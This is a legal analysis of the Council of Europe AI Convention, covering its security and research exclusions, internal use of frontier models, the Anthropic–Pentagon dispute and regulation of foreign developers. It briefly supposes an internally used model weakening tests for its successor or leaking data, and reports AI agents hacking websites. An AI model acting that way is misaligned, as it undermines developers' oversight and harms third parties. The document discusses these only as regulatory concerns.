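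Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a law must authorise surveillance clearly enough for people to understand when it might affect them. The government must have a real security need, intrude no more than that need justifies, and provide safeguards against abuse. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found that the British system violated the right to privacy, partly because no body independent of the government authorised the warrants. This requirement for independent authorisation is more specific than anything in the AI Convention.

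The reply is weaker on what a state must do before anyone's rights suffer. Suppose an intelligence service uses a frontier model to rank travellers by the threat they pose. The European Convention requires a legal basis, a good reason and safeguards, but it does not clearly require the service to test the model for errors before first use, reassess it after an update or document how it works. Articles 14 and 16 of the AI Convention address these steps. A court might infer some of them from proportionality, but only after someone had brought a case about a ranking that the service kept secret.

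The Conference of INGOs is therefore only partly right. The Convention adds procedural duties to existing rights, so the exclusion frees security services from those duties. The effects of this exemption are also hard to observe because, as Ævarsdóttir points out, the reporting duty in Article 24 does not cover security uses.

Ævarsdóttir proposed instead merging the two exclusions into one clause with a test of necessity and deleting Article 3(4). A government would then have had to justify setting the Convention aside. Even when secrecy is a good reason not to tell a suspect about an AI system, it is rarely a reason to skip checking the system's accuracy. Ævarsdóttir also cited the updated version of the Council of Europe's data protection convention, which covers data processing for national security and allows exceptions. This precedent undermines any claim that the organisation's treaties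 cannot cover security work. The Committee of Ministers kept both exclusions.

It is unclear what follows if a state breaches the "understanding" in Article 3(2) that its national security activities comply with international law. If the phrase is a condition, unlawful surveillance loses the exemption and the whole Convention applies to it. If it is a reminder, only the other treaties apply. The commentary's statement that such activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law fits both readings, and the French *étant entendu que* is no clearer.

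The exclusion is thus "blanket" only with respect to the Convention's own duties. Other human rights law still applies, though how much depends on the state. Outside Europe the main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy but, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, does not spell out a test of necessity.

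### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer is based in a Party that applies Chapters II to VI to private companies. The developer trains a new general-purpose model, lets its own staff use it, builds a version for the defence ministry and then releases the model to the public.

| Stage | Does the Convention apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training, and testing in a sealed environment | Not yet | Research exclusion |
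| Testing on real people or live computer networks | Yes, if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Exception to the research exclusion |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Unsettled | The meaning of "made available for use" is uncertain |
| Version for the defence ministry | No | Defence exclusion |
| Public release | Yes | No exclusion applies |

The exclusion for training is provisional, because under paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report a system that becomes available must in principle comply with the Convention "including in regard to" its design and development. A developer that expects to release a model would therefore be wise to record the sources of its training data as it collects the data, because the state may later have to require that information.

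The exception for testing depends on how a developer runs a test, and on the model's abilities only as far as they affect the test. Asking a very capable model about pathogens in a sealed laboratory may have no potential to affect anyone's rights. Testing a much weaker model on real job applicants plainly could affect people's rights, as could letting a model practise hacking on the open internet.

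Whether a hacking test could harm outsiders depends on how well the developer has sealed the environment, and somebody has to check that in advance. But the duty to assess risks applies only if the Convention covers the test. To apply the exception properly, a state would need some way to identify risky tests, even among research that turns out to be exempt.

Gathering training data is another uncertain case. Copying personal information from millions of web pages may interfere with privacy, but the exception covers only "testing or similar activities". The Explanatory Report lists data collection separately from testing, so the Convention probably does not cover collection until the system is released. Data protection law may apply both before and after release.

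The defence exclusion covers the additional training, installation and operation that the developer carries out for the ministry. It does not remove the underlying model from the Convention, because the developer also built that model for civilian customers. If the ministry receives its version before civilian customers receive theirs, the developer can hardly still claim that nobody can use the model. The research exclusion may therefore end for the underlying model, even while the ministry's own use stays outside the Convention. A model trained solely for military use would be outside the Convention throughout its lifecycle.

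The simplest stage is public release, when the state must apply Chapters II to VI to the developer. Selling the model to a few selected companies would also make it "available for use", since the phrase does not mean available to everyone. When the developer starts work on a successor, the research exclusion can cover the new model while the released one remains within the Convention.

### Models that only the developer's staff use

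By December 2026 the leading developers had stronger models than any they had released and were using them in their own research. The Convention was drafted with a simpler sequence in mind, in which a company researches a system, finishes it and supplies it to users. Neither Article 3(3) nor its commentary addresses a model that a company uses internally for months or never releases.

The argument that internal use does not count as making a system available for use starts from paragraph 15 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. That paragraph lists "supply/making the systems available for use" as a single lifecycle activity, after testing and before deployment. Pairing the phrase with supply suggests that a developer makes a system available by giving it to someone else. Employees who try out a model and report its faults also look much like part of the research.

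On the other side, Article 3(3) contains no words such as "on the market" or "to the public". A model that thousands of employees rely on every day is available for use in the ordinary sense, and not all of them are studying it. The drafters also wanted to cover every activity from design to retirement "no matter which actor is involved", so it would be odd to exempt a fully operational system just because its maker is its only user.

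In some cases, a state may be able to avoid deciding whether a model counts as available, because the exclusion covers only "research and development activities regarding" an unavailable system. If a developer's personnel department uses an unreleased model to rank job applicants, it is recruiting rather than researching the model, so the Convention should apply either way.

This approach works less well for AI research itself, the use that matters most. When staff use an unreleased model to write code for its successor, they are doing research and development on the successor, which is certainly not available yet. The exclusion would seem to cover that work, and might cover it even if the older model were already on sale. One could answer that operating the older model is a separate activity, which the Convention covers if internal use counts. The text gives this distinction little support,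 and it would be difficult to apply in a company where models take part in most of the research.

Whether internal use counts as availability matters because a model with access to a developer's computers could introduce faults into code, leak confidential data or weaken the tests meant for its successor, and people outside the company might not find out. If internal use counts, Article 16's provision for testing before "first use" suggests that the model should be tested before employees get access, and the state needs measures for monitoring it afterwards. Otherwise, the state may have no obligations for the model under the Convention until its release.

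Paragraph 34 extends the Convention back to a system's design and development only when the system becomes available, so the exemption never ends for a model that the developer never releases. On the narrow reading, a developer that kept its most capable model for itself would stay exempt longer than a competitor that sold a weaker one. This is hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to match its measures to the severity of the risk.

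The broader reading therefore fits the Convention's purpose better, at least when employees use a model routinely and give it access to important systems. But a government could reasonably defend the narrow reading from the text, and no body has yet ruled on the question. Article 22 permits a state to settle the matter for itself by covering internal use in its national law. The duty to protect life under human rights law also does not depend on whether a dangerous system is on sale.

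### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a US frontier developer and the US government fought in court over limits on military and surveillance use of the developer's AI. The Convention does not govern the dispute because the United States has signed but not ratified it. The case is still relevant because it concerns the uses that Articles 3(2) and 3(4) leave to national law and contracts.

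The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

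In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore less about the uses themselves than about who should set the limits.

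On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

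The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The court also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two to one, under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers the risk of a supplier manipulating a product to deny its function, even if the supplier's motives are good. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's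 behaviour when it trains each new version. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. It had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive or subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces agreed restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the label.

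Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands until a court decides otherwise. Neither court had to decide whether a government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

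The Convention would have changed little if the United States had been a Party. Autonomous weapons fall under the defence exclusion. Surveillance of Americans by the Defense Department would fall under either that exclusion or the security one, though the International Covenant would still prohibit arbitrary interference with their privacy. The Convention normally covers public procurement, but this procurement was for defence, and no rule in the Convention protects a supplier for insisting on safeguards.

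The Convention would have applied to civilian use of the same product, Claude Gov. In August 2025 Anthropic and the US government's purchasing agency announced an agreement to supply it to the civilian executive, the legislature and the judiciary. The Convention would cover a court using it to summarise evidence, but not an army unit using it to choose targets.

The disputed clause allowing "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law already restrains the government. Because of the exclusions, ratifying the Convention would not by itself have made any further military use unlawful. Amodei's point about surveillance is close to the critics' objection to Article 3(2). General rights to privacy exist, but lawmakers have not turned them into specific safeguards for what AI can now do.

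Anthropic's contract included two such safeguards, but they were weak because the company could not observe or enforce compliance. Hegseth's objection that a vendor should not hold a veto over the military also has some merit, since voters did not choose Anthropic and a company can abandon its restrictions when a large enough contract depends on it. These are reasons for legislatures to set the limits themselves, but the Convention does not require them to do so for defence.

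## Reaching a developer based in another country

Article 3(1)(b) obliges every Party to address the risks of AI from private companies, without excepting foreign ones. Most frontier developers, however, are based in the United States or China, and neither country has ratified the Convention. A Party can hope that the home state, where the developer is established, will regulate it, or the Party can regulate the developer itself as a host state, where people use the developer's models. The Convention gives a host state no new power over foreign companies.

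### The clause on territory

Article 32 is the Convention's only clause on territory. It allows a state to specify, when it signs or ratifies, the territories to which the treaty will apply, and to add others later. This mainly helps states with overseas territories. The United Kingdom, for example, could ratify for the mainland and extend the treaty to Gibraltar afterwards. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, a state that left out part of its own territory without a valid reason would act against the treaty's object and purpose. Ukraine has an obvious reason to exclude the areas under Russian occupation, and its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, does so until it regains control of them.

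Neither Article 32 nor any other article of the AI Convention deals with a company that builds a model in one country and serves users in another. Other Council of Europe treaties do address this problem. The 2001 Cybercrime Convention, for example, requires each Party to empower its authorities to demand subscriber data from any provider "offering its services in the territory", even one based elsewhere. The AI Convention has no similar power, and no procedure for one Party's authorities to gather evidence or collect fines for another.

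Article 25 of the Convention places a general duty on Parties to co-operate and requires them to exchange useful information "as appropriate", including on risks that have arisen in the private sector. The Explanatory Report describes this as a duty to give "the greatest measure of assistance", but the article sets no deadline and names no office to contact. If a Norwegian regulator asked another Party what it knew about a developer, that Party could reply that sharing the information was not appropriate. Parties may also invite countries outside the treaty to take part in these exchanges, but those countries have no duty to accept.

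Because the Convention has no clause on conduct abroad, host states also cannot use a developer's nationality as an excuse for inaction. Article 3(1)(b) covers activities "by private actors" without specifying where they take place or who owns the company. Norway's declaration, which applies Chapters II to VI to private actors, does not distinguish between Norwegian and foreign companies either. A host state must therefore address foreign developers, and general international law determines how much it can do.

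### Making rules and enforcing them

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules for people abroad from its power to enforce them. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events elsewhere. Many lawyers now think the Court allowed too much of that freedom, and they expect a genuine connection between a state and whatever it regulates.

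A foreign developer that serves users in a country has a genuine connection to that country. Norway has charged value added tax since 2011 on digital services that foreign companies sell to Norwegian consumers, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market.

The connection is weaker for rules that have less to do with those users. Norway can clearly require labels on AI-generated images that people see in Norway. It can also defend a rule about how a developer tests a model before offering it there, even if all the testing happens in California. A rule against training larger models anywhere in the world would be much harder to justify. Few governments would accept that a possible future danger entitles one country to control research in another, even if Norway argued that a catastrophe caused by such a model would reach Norway too.

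The limits on enforcement are stricter. Norwegian inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco or seize a server in Texas without American consent. Norway cannot expect an American court to collect a fine, because American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. California's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes such penalties.

The same statute generally does allow a person to enforce a foreign judgment for compensation. A Norwegian injured by a chatbot's bad advice might collect damages in California even when the Norwegian regulator could not collect a fine. Defamation is an exception. A 2010 federal law bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech, so someone whom a chatbot falsely called a thief might be unable to collect there.

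Clearview AI, a New York company that built a face search engine from photographs on the web, shows how hard it can be to enforce rules against a developer based abroad. Between 2022 and 2024, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection authorities fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct and that it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

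### The American position since the signature

The United States signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, under President Biden. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the signature, with no ratification, reservation or declaration. The November entries in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) do not mention the Convention. The signature therefore seems to have survived President Trump's directive of January 2026. The Record's *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties* reports that the directive withdrew the country from dozens of international organisations, conventions and agreements. The directive did cover the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

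The Trump administration appears to have made no public statement about the Convention, but it has openly opposed international AI rules. In February, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

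The administration does accept some international co-operation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, although the government had not yet decided how to proceed. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), it mainly sets out principles and working arrangements but creates no binding common export controls. Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed both this declaration and the Convention.

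The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) considers US ratification under Trump "highly unlikely", and the administration dislikes human rights treaties as well as AI treaties. One could still argue that the Convention fits Kratsios's preference for "local" AI governance, because it creates no international regulator and lets each government choose its measures. American negotiators worked hard for that flexibility.

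### What ratification would take

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. Even before Trump's return to office, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* said it was hard to see the Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. The US record on such treaties supports this view. The United States took almost 15 years to ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights after signing it, and it has never ratified the UN conventions on discrimination against women and on children's rights. In 2012 the UN convention on disability fell five votes short in the Senate, although its supporters argued that American law already met its standards.

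A US president can sometimes join a treaty without the Senate's consent by treating it as an executive agreement, as President Obama did in 2013 with the Minamata Convention on mercury. This is easiest to defend when the country can comply under its existing laws. A future president could make that case for the AI Convention, especially by choosing to address private companies through "other appropriate measures". But the next president could withdraw just as easily, with little more than three months' notice.

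The Convention's ban on nearly all reservations is a further obstacle, because the Senate usually insists on reservations when it approves a human rights treaty, for instance to protect free speech. The Convention would not allow a free speech reservation. The Senate also tends to add a declaration that American courts cannot apply the treaty until Congress passes a law to implement it. The Convention would probably allow this declaration, because it concerns the treaty's domestic effect and does not alter what the United States owes the other Parties.

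### The federal clause

The Convention permits only one reservation, in Article 33. A federal state may accept its obligations only so far as they are consistent with the basic principles that divide power between its central government and its constituent states. The central government remains fully bound. If a provision falls within the powers of the constituent states, and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must inform them of it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If they refuse, the federal government has still met its obligations under the treaty.

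The United States did not make this reservation when it signed, but it could do so on ratifying. It made a similar one when it ratified the Cybercrime Convention, whose federal clause the Council of Europe cites as a precedent. According to the Explanatory Report, any resulting gaps in coverage must be based on the country's constitution or other fundamental principles about the division of powers, so a federal government cannot use the clause merely because it prefers not to legislate.

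The reservation should therefore make less difference to frontier developers than it first appears to. Congress can regulate commerce between American states, which plainly includes selling access to a chatbot nationwide, so the United States could not credibly claim that its constitution prevents it from requiring safety tests. The reservation would matter more for subjects that the states traditionally govern, such as compensation for injuries, and for the use of AI by state police and schools.

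Article 33, the federal clause, would also fit poorly with the Trump administration's policy. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the United States joined the Convention and relied on the clause, the federal government would have to encourage states to put the Convention into effect.

### What binds American developers already

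The most specific American rules for frontier developers come from California, New York and Illinois. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the first two states' laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
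| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Rules similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

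The Convention does not require a Party to make developers publish safety frameworks or incident reports, so these states already require more of developers on catastrophic risk than the treaty would. SB 53 also covers some unreleased models. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the Convention may not cover those models at all. However, these three laws do not give people whom an AI system has treated unfairly the information and complaint procedures that Article 14 of the Convention requires. Americans have to rely on other laws for those, such as discrimination and consumer protection laws.

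Most federal AI measures in the United States are voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government review models for security risks before release, according to Nextgov. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, which The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes as a response to concerns about the technology. Euronews contrasts the accord with the EU's approach in *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). If the United States ever ratified the Convention, it could cite the accord to the other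 Parties as a voluntary measure against the risks from its companies.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None would override stronger state laws.

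People in other countries benefit from American rules indirectly. Anyone can read a published safety framework, and a safeguard that a developer adds to satisfy California often protects every user of the model. But Norway has no say in these rules and no right to see the incident reports. If California repealed SB 53, no other government would have grounds to complain under the Convention.

### China

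China is neither a member nor an observer of the Council of Europe and, as GPPi points out, could not take part in the negotiations. It could therefore join only by unanimous invitation. The preamble also refers to co-operation with states that "share the same values" and opposes the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. Several European Parties would find it hard to reconcile this language with inviting China.

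China has shown no sign of wanting to join the Convention. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the United Nations framework. On 16 November its foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive groupings in AI, as 观察者网 reported. The ministry was responding to questions about the American-led supply chain declaration, but the same objection could be made to the Convention, because each existing Party can veto newcomers.

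Chinese developers face extensive rules at home, but China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to those offered only abroad. The measures therefore give little protection to a Norwegian who uses a Chinese chatbot.

Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. A host state may then have no foreign service to regulate. A Norwegian hospital, for example, could run such a model on its own computers without further contact with the developer. Norway could impose strict duties on the hospital but could do almost nothing to make the developer test its next model, because the developer may earn nothing in Norway and has already given the current model away.

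### What a host state can do by itself

A host state's main advantage is control over access to its own market. It can make a developer's right to serve local users conditional on testing, disclosure or a complaint procedure. It can require the company to appoint a local representative, so that officials have someone to send demands to. If the company disobeys, the state can fine it or, as a last resort, restrict the service.

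In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI made these changes because it risked losing a large market, and Italy had no help from the American authorities.

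The same authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. This kept many people from using the app, but the authority did not get the answers it wanted about how DeepSeek handled their data.

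Brazil has shown that a government can pressure a foreign company into complying with its orders. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. The court also froze the accounts of Starlink, another company that Elon Musk controls. X appointed a representative and paid its fines, and the service returned in October. Few other states could do the same, because Brazil's leverage came from X's millions of users there and a related company's money in the country.

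European states also have to respect human rights when they block a service. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a service for hosting web pages, to block one page. This also cut off the academic site of a student who had no connection to that page. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression. Blocking a general-purpose chatbot raises a similar problem, since most people use it for harmless purposes. Article 3 of the AI Convention also forbids a state from limiting its human rights obligations when it addresses the risks from companies. A state would therefore need a clear legal basis for blocking and a good reason for not using a narrower measure, such as requiring the developer to disable one feature.

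In practice, a developer can also leave a small host state's market at little cost, or offer it a weaker product. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models for text and images from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. The EU has some 450 million people, while Norway has fewer than six million. A host state may also face pressure from the developer's home government. Nextgov reports that American officials have warned EU countries against further AI regulation, and in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies.

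### An American chatbot in Norway

Suppose the Convention is in force, Norway has ratified it and kept its declaration, and the United States has not ratified it. A California developer with no office, staff or servers in Norway sells chatbot subscriptions to Norwegians over the internet. Several users fall seriously ill after following the chatbot's medical advice, and one complains to a Norwegian regulator. To isolate the Convention's contribution, suppose also that Norway relies only on its own legislation and not on the EU rules it adopts as a member of the European Economic Area.

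| What Norway wants | Can Norwegian law require it? | What Norway can do if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A working complaint procedure for users in Norway | Yes | Fine the developer or restrict the service |
| The results of the developer's safety tests, stored in California | Yes, as a condition of serving Norwegians | Fine the developer or restrict the service, but not seize the records |
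| An inspection of the developer's offices | Only by agreement | Restrict the service, if access was a condition of offering it |
| A Norwegian clinic's suspension of its own tool based on the model | Yes | Enforce the order against the clinic |
| A halt to training the developer's next model | Very doubtful | Almost nothing |

The developer may well co-operate without coercion. In 2021 the Norwegian data protection authority fined Grindr, a California dating app with no establishment in the European Economic Area, 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers. Grindr appealed instead of ignoring the fine, then sued the Norwegian state in Oslo, where it lost in 2024. A company that hopes to keep its Norwegian customers and sell to governments elsewhere has good reasons to engage with the legal process too.

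If the chatbot company ignored a fine, Norway could try to collect it from the company's money in Norway. For example, if a Norwegian business owed the company for a month's use of the model, a Norwegian court might seize that payment. Consumers' payments are harder to seize because they usually pass through card companies and app stores within seconds. Norway could then order app stores to remove the app and internet providers to block the site, though people could still get around a block with software that hides their location.

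Norway could do all this without the Convention, which only adds obligations. If Norway had no rules for the chatbot because the developer was American, it would breach Article 3(1)(b). If it adopted reasonable rules, it would not be at fault merely because a company in California disobeyed them. Article 14 is harder to satisfy because it requires complaints to be effective. A regulator that received complaints but could never get an answer from the developer would not meet that standard, so Norway might have to restrict the service or act against the businesses that build on it.

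Even if the United States ratified the Convention, Norwegian orders would still have no force in California. Norway could ask the United States for information under Article 25 and raise its concerns with the other Parties. The United States would have a duty to the other Parties to address the risks from its companies, but it would choose the measures itself and might choose ones that protected only Americans.

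### Must a home state protect people abroad?

Such a choice would not obviously breach the Convention. Article 4 relies on each Party's existing human rights obligations, so if those stop at the border, Article 4 does too. Article 3(1)(b), however, refers to risks and impacts without limiting them to people in the Party's own territory, whereas Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects only people within the "jurisdiction" of the states that have joined it. One can therefore argue that a home state must at least consider the foreign users of its companies' models. The EU's declaration is narrower, because the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that sell or use AI "in the European Union". Mistral's sales to users in Brazil would fall outside that promise.

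The European Court of Human Rights has been reluctant to extend states' duties to people abroad. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained that 33 states had done too little about climate change. They argued that the other 32 states had jurisdiction over them because emissions from those states harmed them in Portugal. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that jurisdiction outside a state's territory depends on control over a person, not just over something that affects the person's interests. On the applicants' theory, a state could owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

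The reasoning applies readily to AI. If lax British regulation let Google DeepMind, which does its research in London, release a model that helped an attacker poison a reservoir in Norway, the victims could hardly show that the United Kingdom had control over them. Causation would be easier to show, because a single company's release of a model is much easier to trace than a whole country's emissions. But the Court did not base its decision on causation, and the concern about duties to people almost anywhere is at least as great for a chatbot used all over the world.

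An earlier judgment may help people abroad bring privacy complaints. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), two men living in the United States and Germany complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their messages. The Court held that any interference took place in the United Kingdom, where the agencies collected and searched the messages, so the complaint fell within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction even though the men lived elsewhere. A user in Brazil might argue by analogy that a company in London interferes with her privacy in London when it stores and reads her conversations with a chatbot. The analogy is imperfect because that case concerned the state's own surveillance, and the Court has not decided whether the same reasoning covers a failure to regulate a company.

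Other human rights bodies go further than the Strasbourg court. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered that people abroad fall within a state's jurisdiction when an activity under that state's effective control harms them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar approach in 2021 in *Sacchi and Others v. Argentina and Others*, a complaint about carbon emissions. The UN Human Rights Committee also reads the right to life in the International Covenant as requiring states to regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere, which is almost exactly the situation in the reservoir case.

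These authorities carry little weight where frontier developers are based. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Strasbourg court considered the Inter-American opinion and the children's rights decision but declined to follow them. Of the Convention's signatories, only Uruguay is subject to the Inter-American Court. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant protects only people who are both in a state's territory and under its jurisdiction, and China has never ratified the Covenant.

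States also owe duties to one another. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court said that the duty to prevent serious environmental harm includes regulating private companies. Neither concerns AI, but the *Corfu Channel* rule could plausibly apply to cyberattacks. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If the American authorities knew that such intrusions were continuing and did nothing, Australia could credibly argue that the United States had failed in its duty. Australia would still need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States has not accepted the International Court's general jurisdiction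 since the 1980s.

A person harmed in another country will often do better to sue the company in its home courts. The UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers in 2019, and Nigerian communities in 2021, to sue British parent companies in England over pollution by their subsidiaries. A Norwegian can sue a developer in California, but the court may decide that another country is better suited to hear the case, and the developer's terms of use may require arbitration.

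The victim may also have a claim against her own government. Norway has jurisdiction over people in Norway, including those whom a foreign company's model harms. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), the European Court held that Moldova still had to use the diplomatic, economic and legal means available to it to protect people in a region it did not control. That situation is very different, but the principle suits a state whose residents are harmed by a developer abroad. Norway could not defend itself merely by saying that the company was in California, and a court could examine how Norway had used the means available to it.

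## The European Union's AI Act as the means of application

The EU is the only signatory that has ratified the Convention. Its AI Act, which sets detailed rules for frontier developers, including American and Chinese ones, entered into force on 1 August 2024, five weeks before the EU signed the Convention. In its declaration on private actors, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to companies through the Act. The Convention's effect in Europe on developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore depends on what the Act requires, how firmly the EU enforces it, and whether the Convention would stop the EU from relaxing it.

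### From signature to ratification

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments vote, authorised the EU to sign the convention in August 2024. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June 2025, began the ratification procedure. The European Parliament must consent before the Council decides by qualified majority (at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population). Parliament can accept or reject the treaty but cannot change it.

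Two parliamentary committees recommended consent in late January 2026. *Council of Europe AI Convention* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the committees considered the treaty compatible with the AI Act and saw it as a way to promote a global framework without affecting the EU's stricter rules. Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted its decision on 21 April, and the EU deposited its ratification on 15 May.

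The Commission called the Convention a "common minimum standard" and stressed that it could reach countries that the Act does not. It did not argue that EU law needed the treaty. The Commission thus expected the Convention to change other countries' laws more than the EU's.

### What "exclusively" means

Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU implements the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act "and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". *Acquis* means the EU's existing body of law, so the second phrase makes "exclusively" much less restrictive. The decision's examples include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, two directives against discrimination, and the rules on unsafe and defective products. The EU already uses some of these laws against AI companies. In January 2026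 the Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

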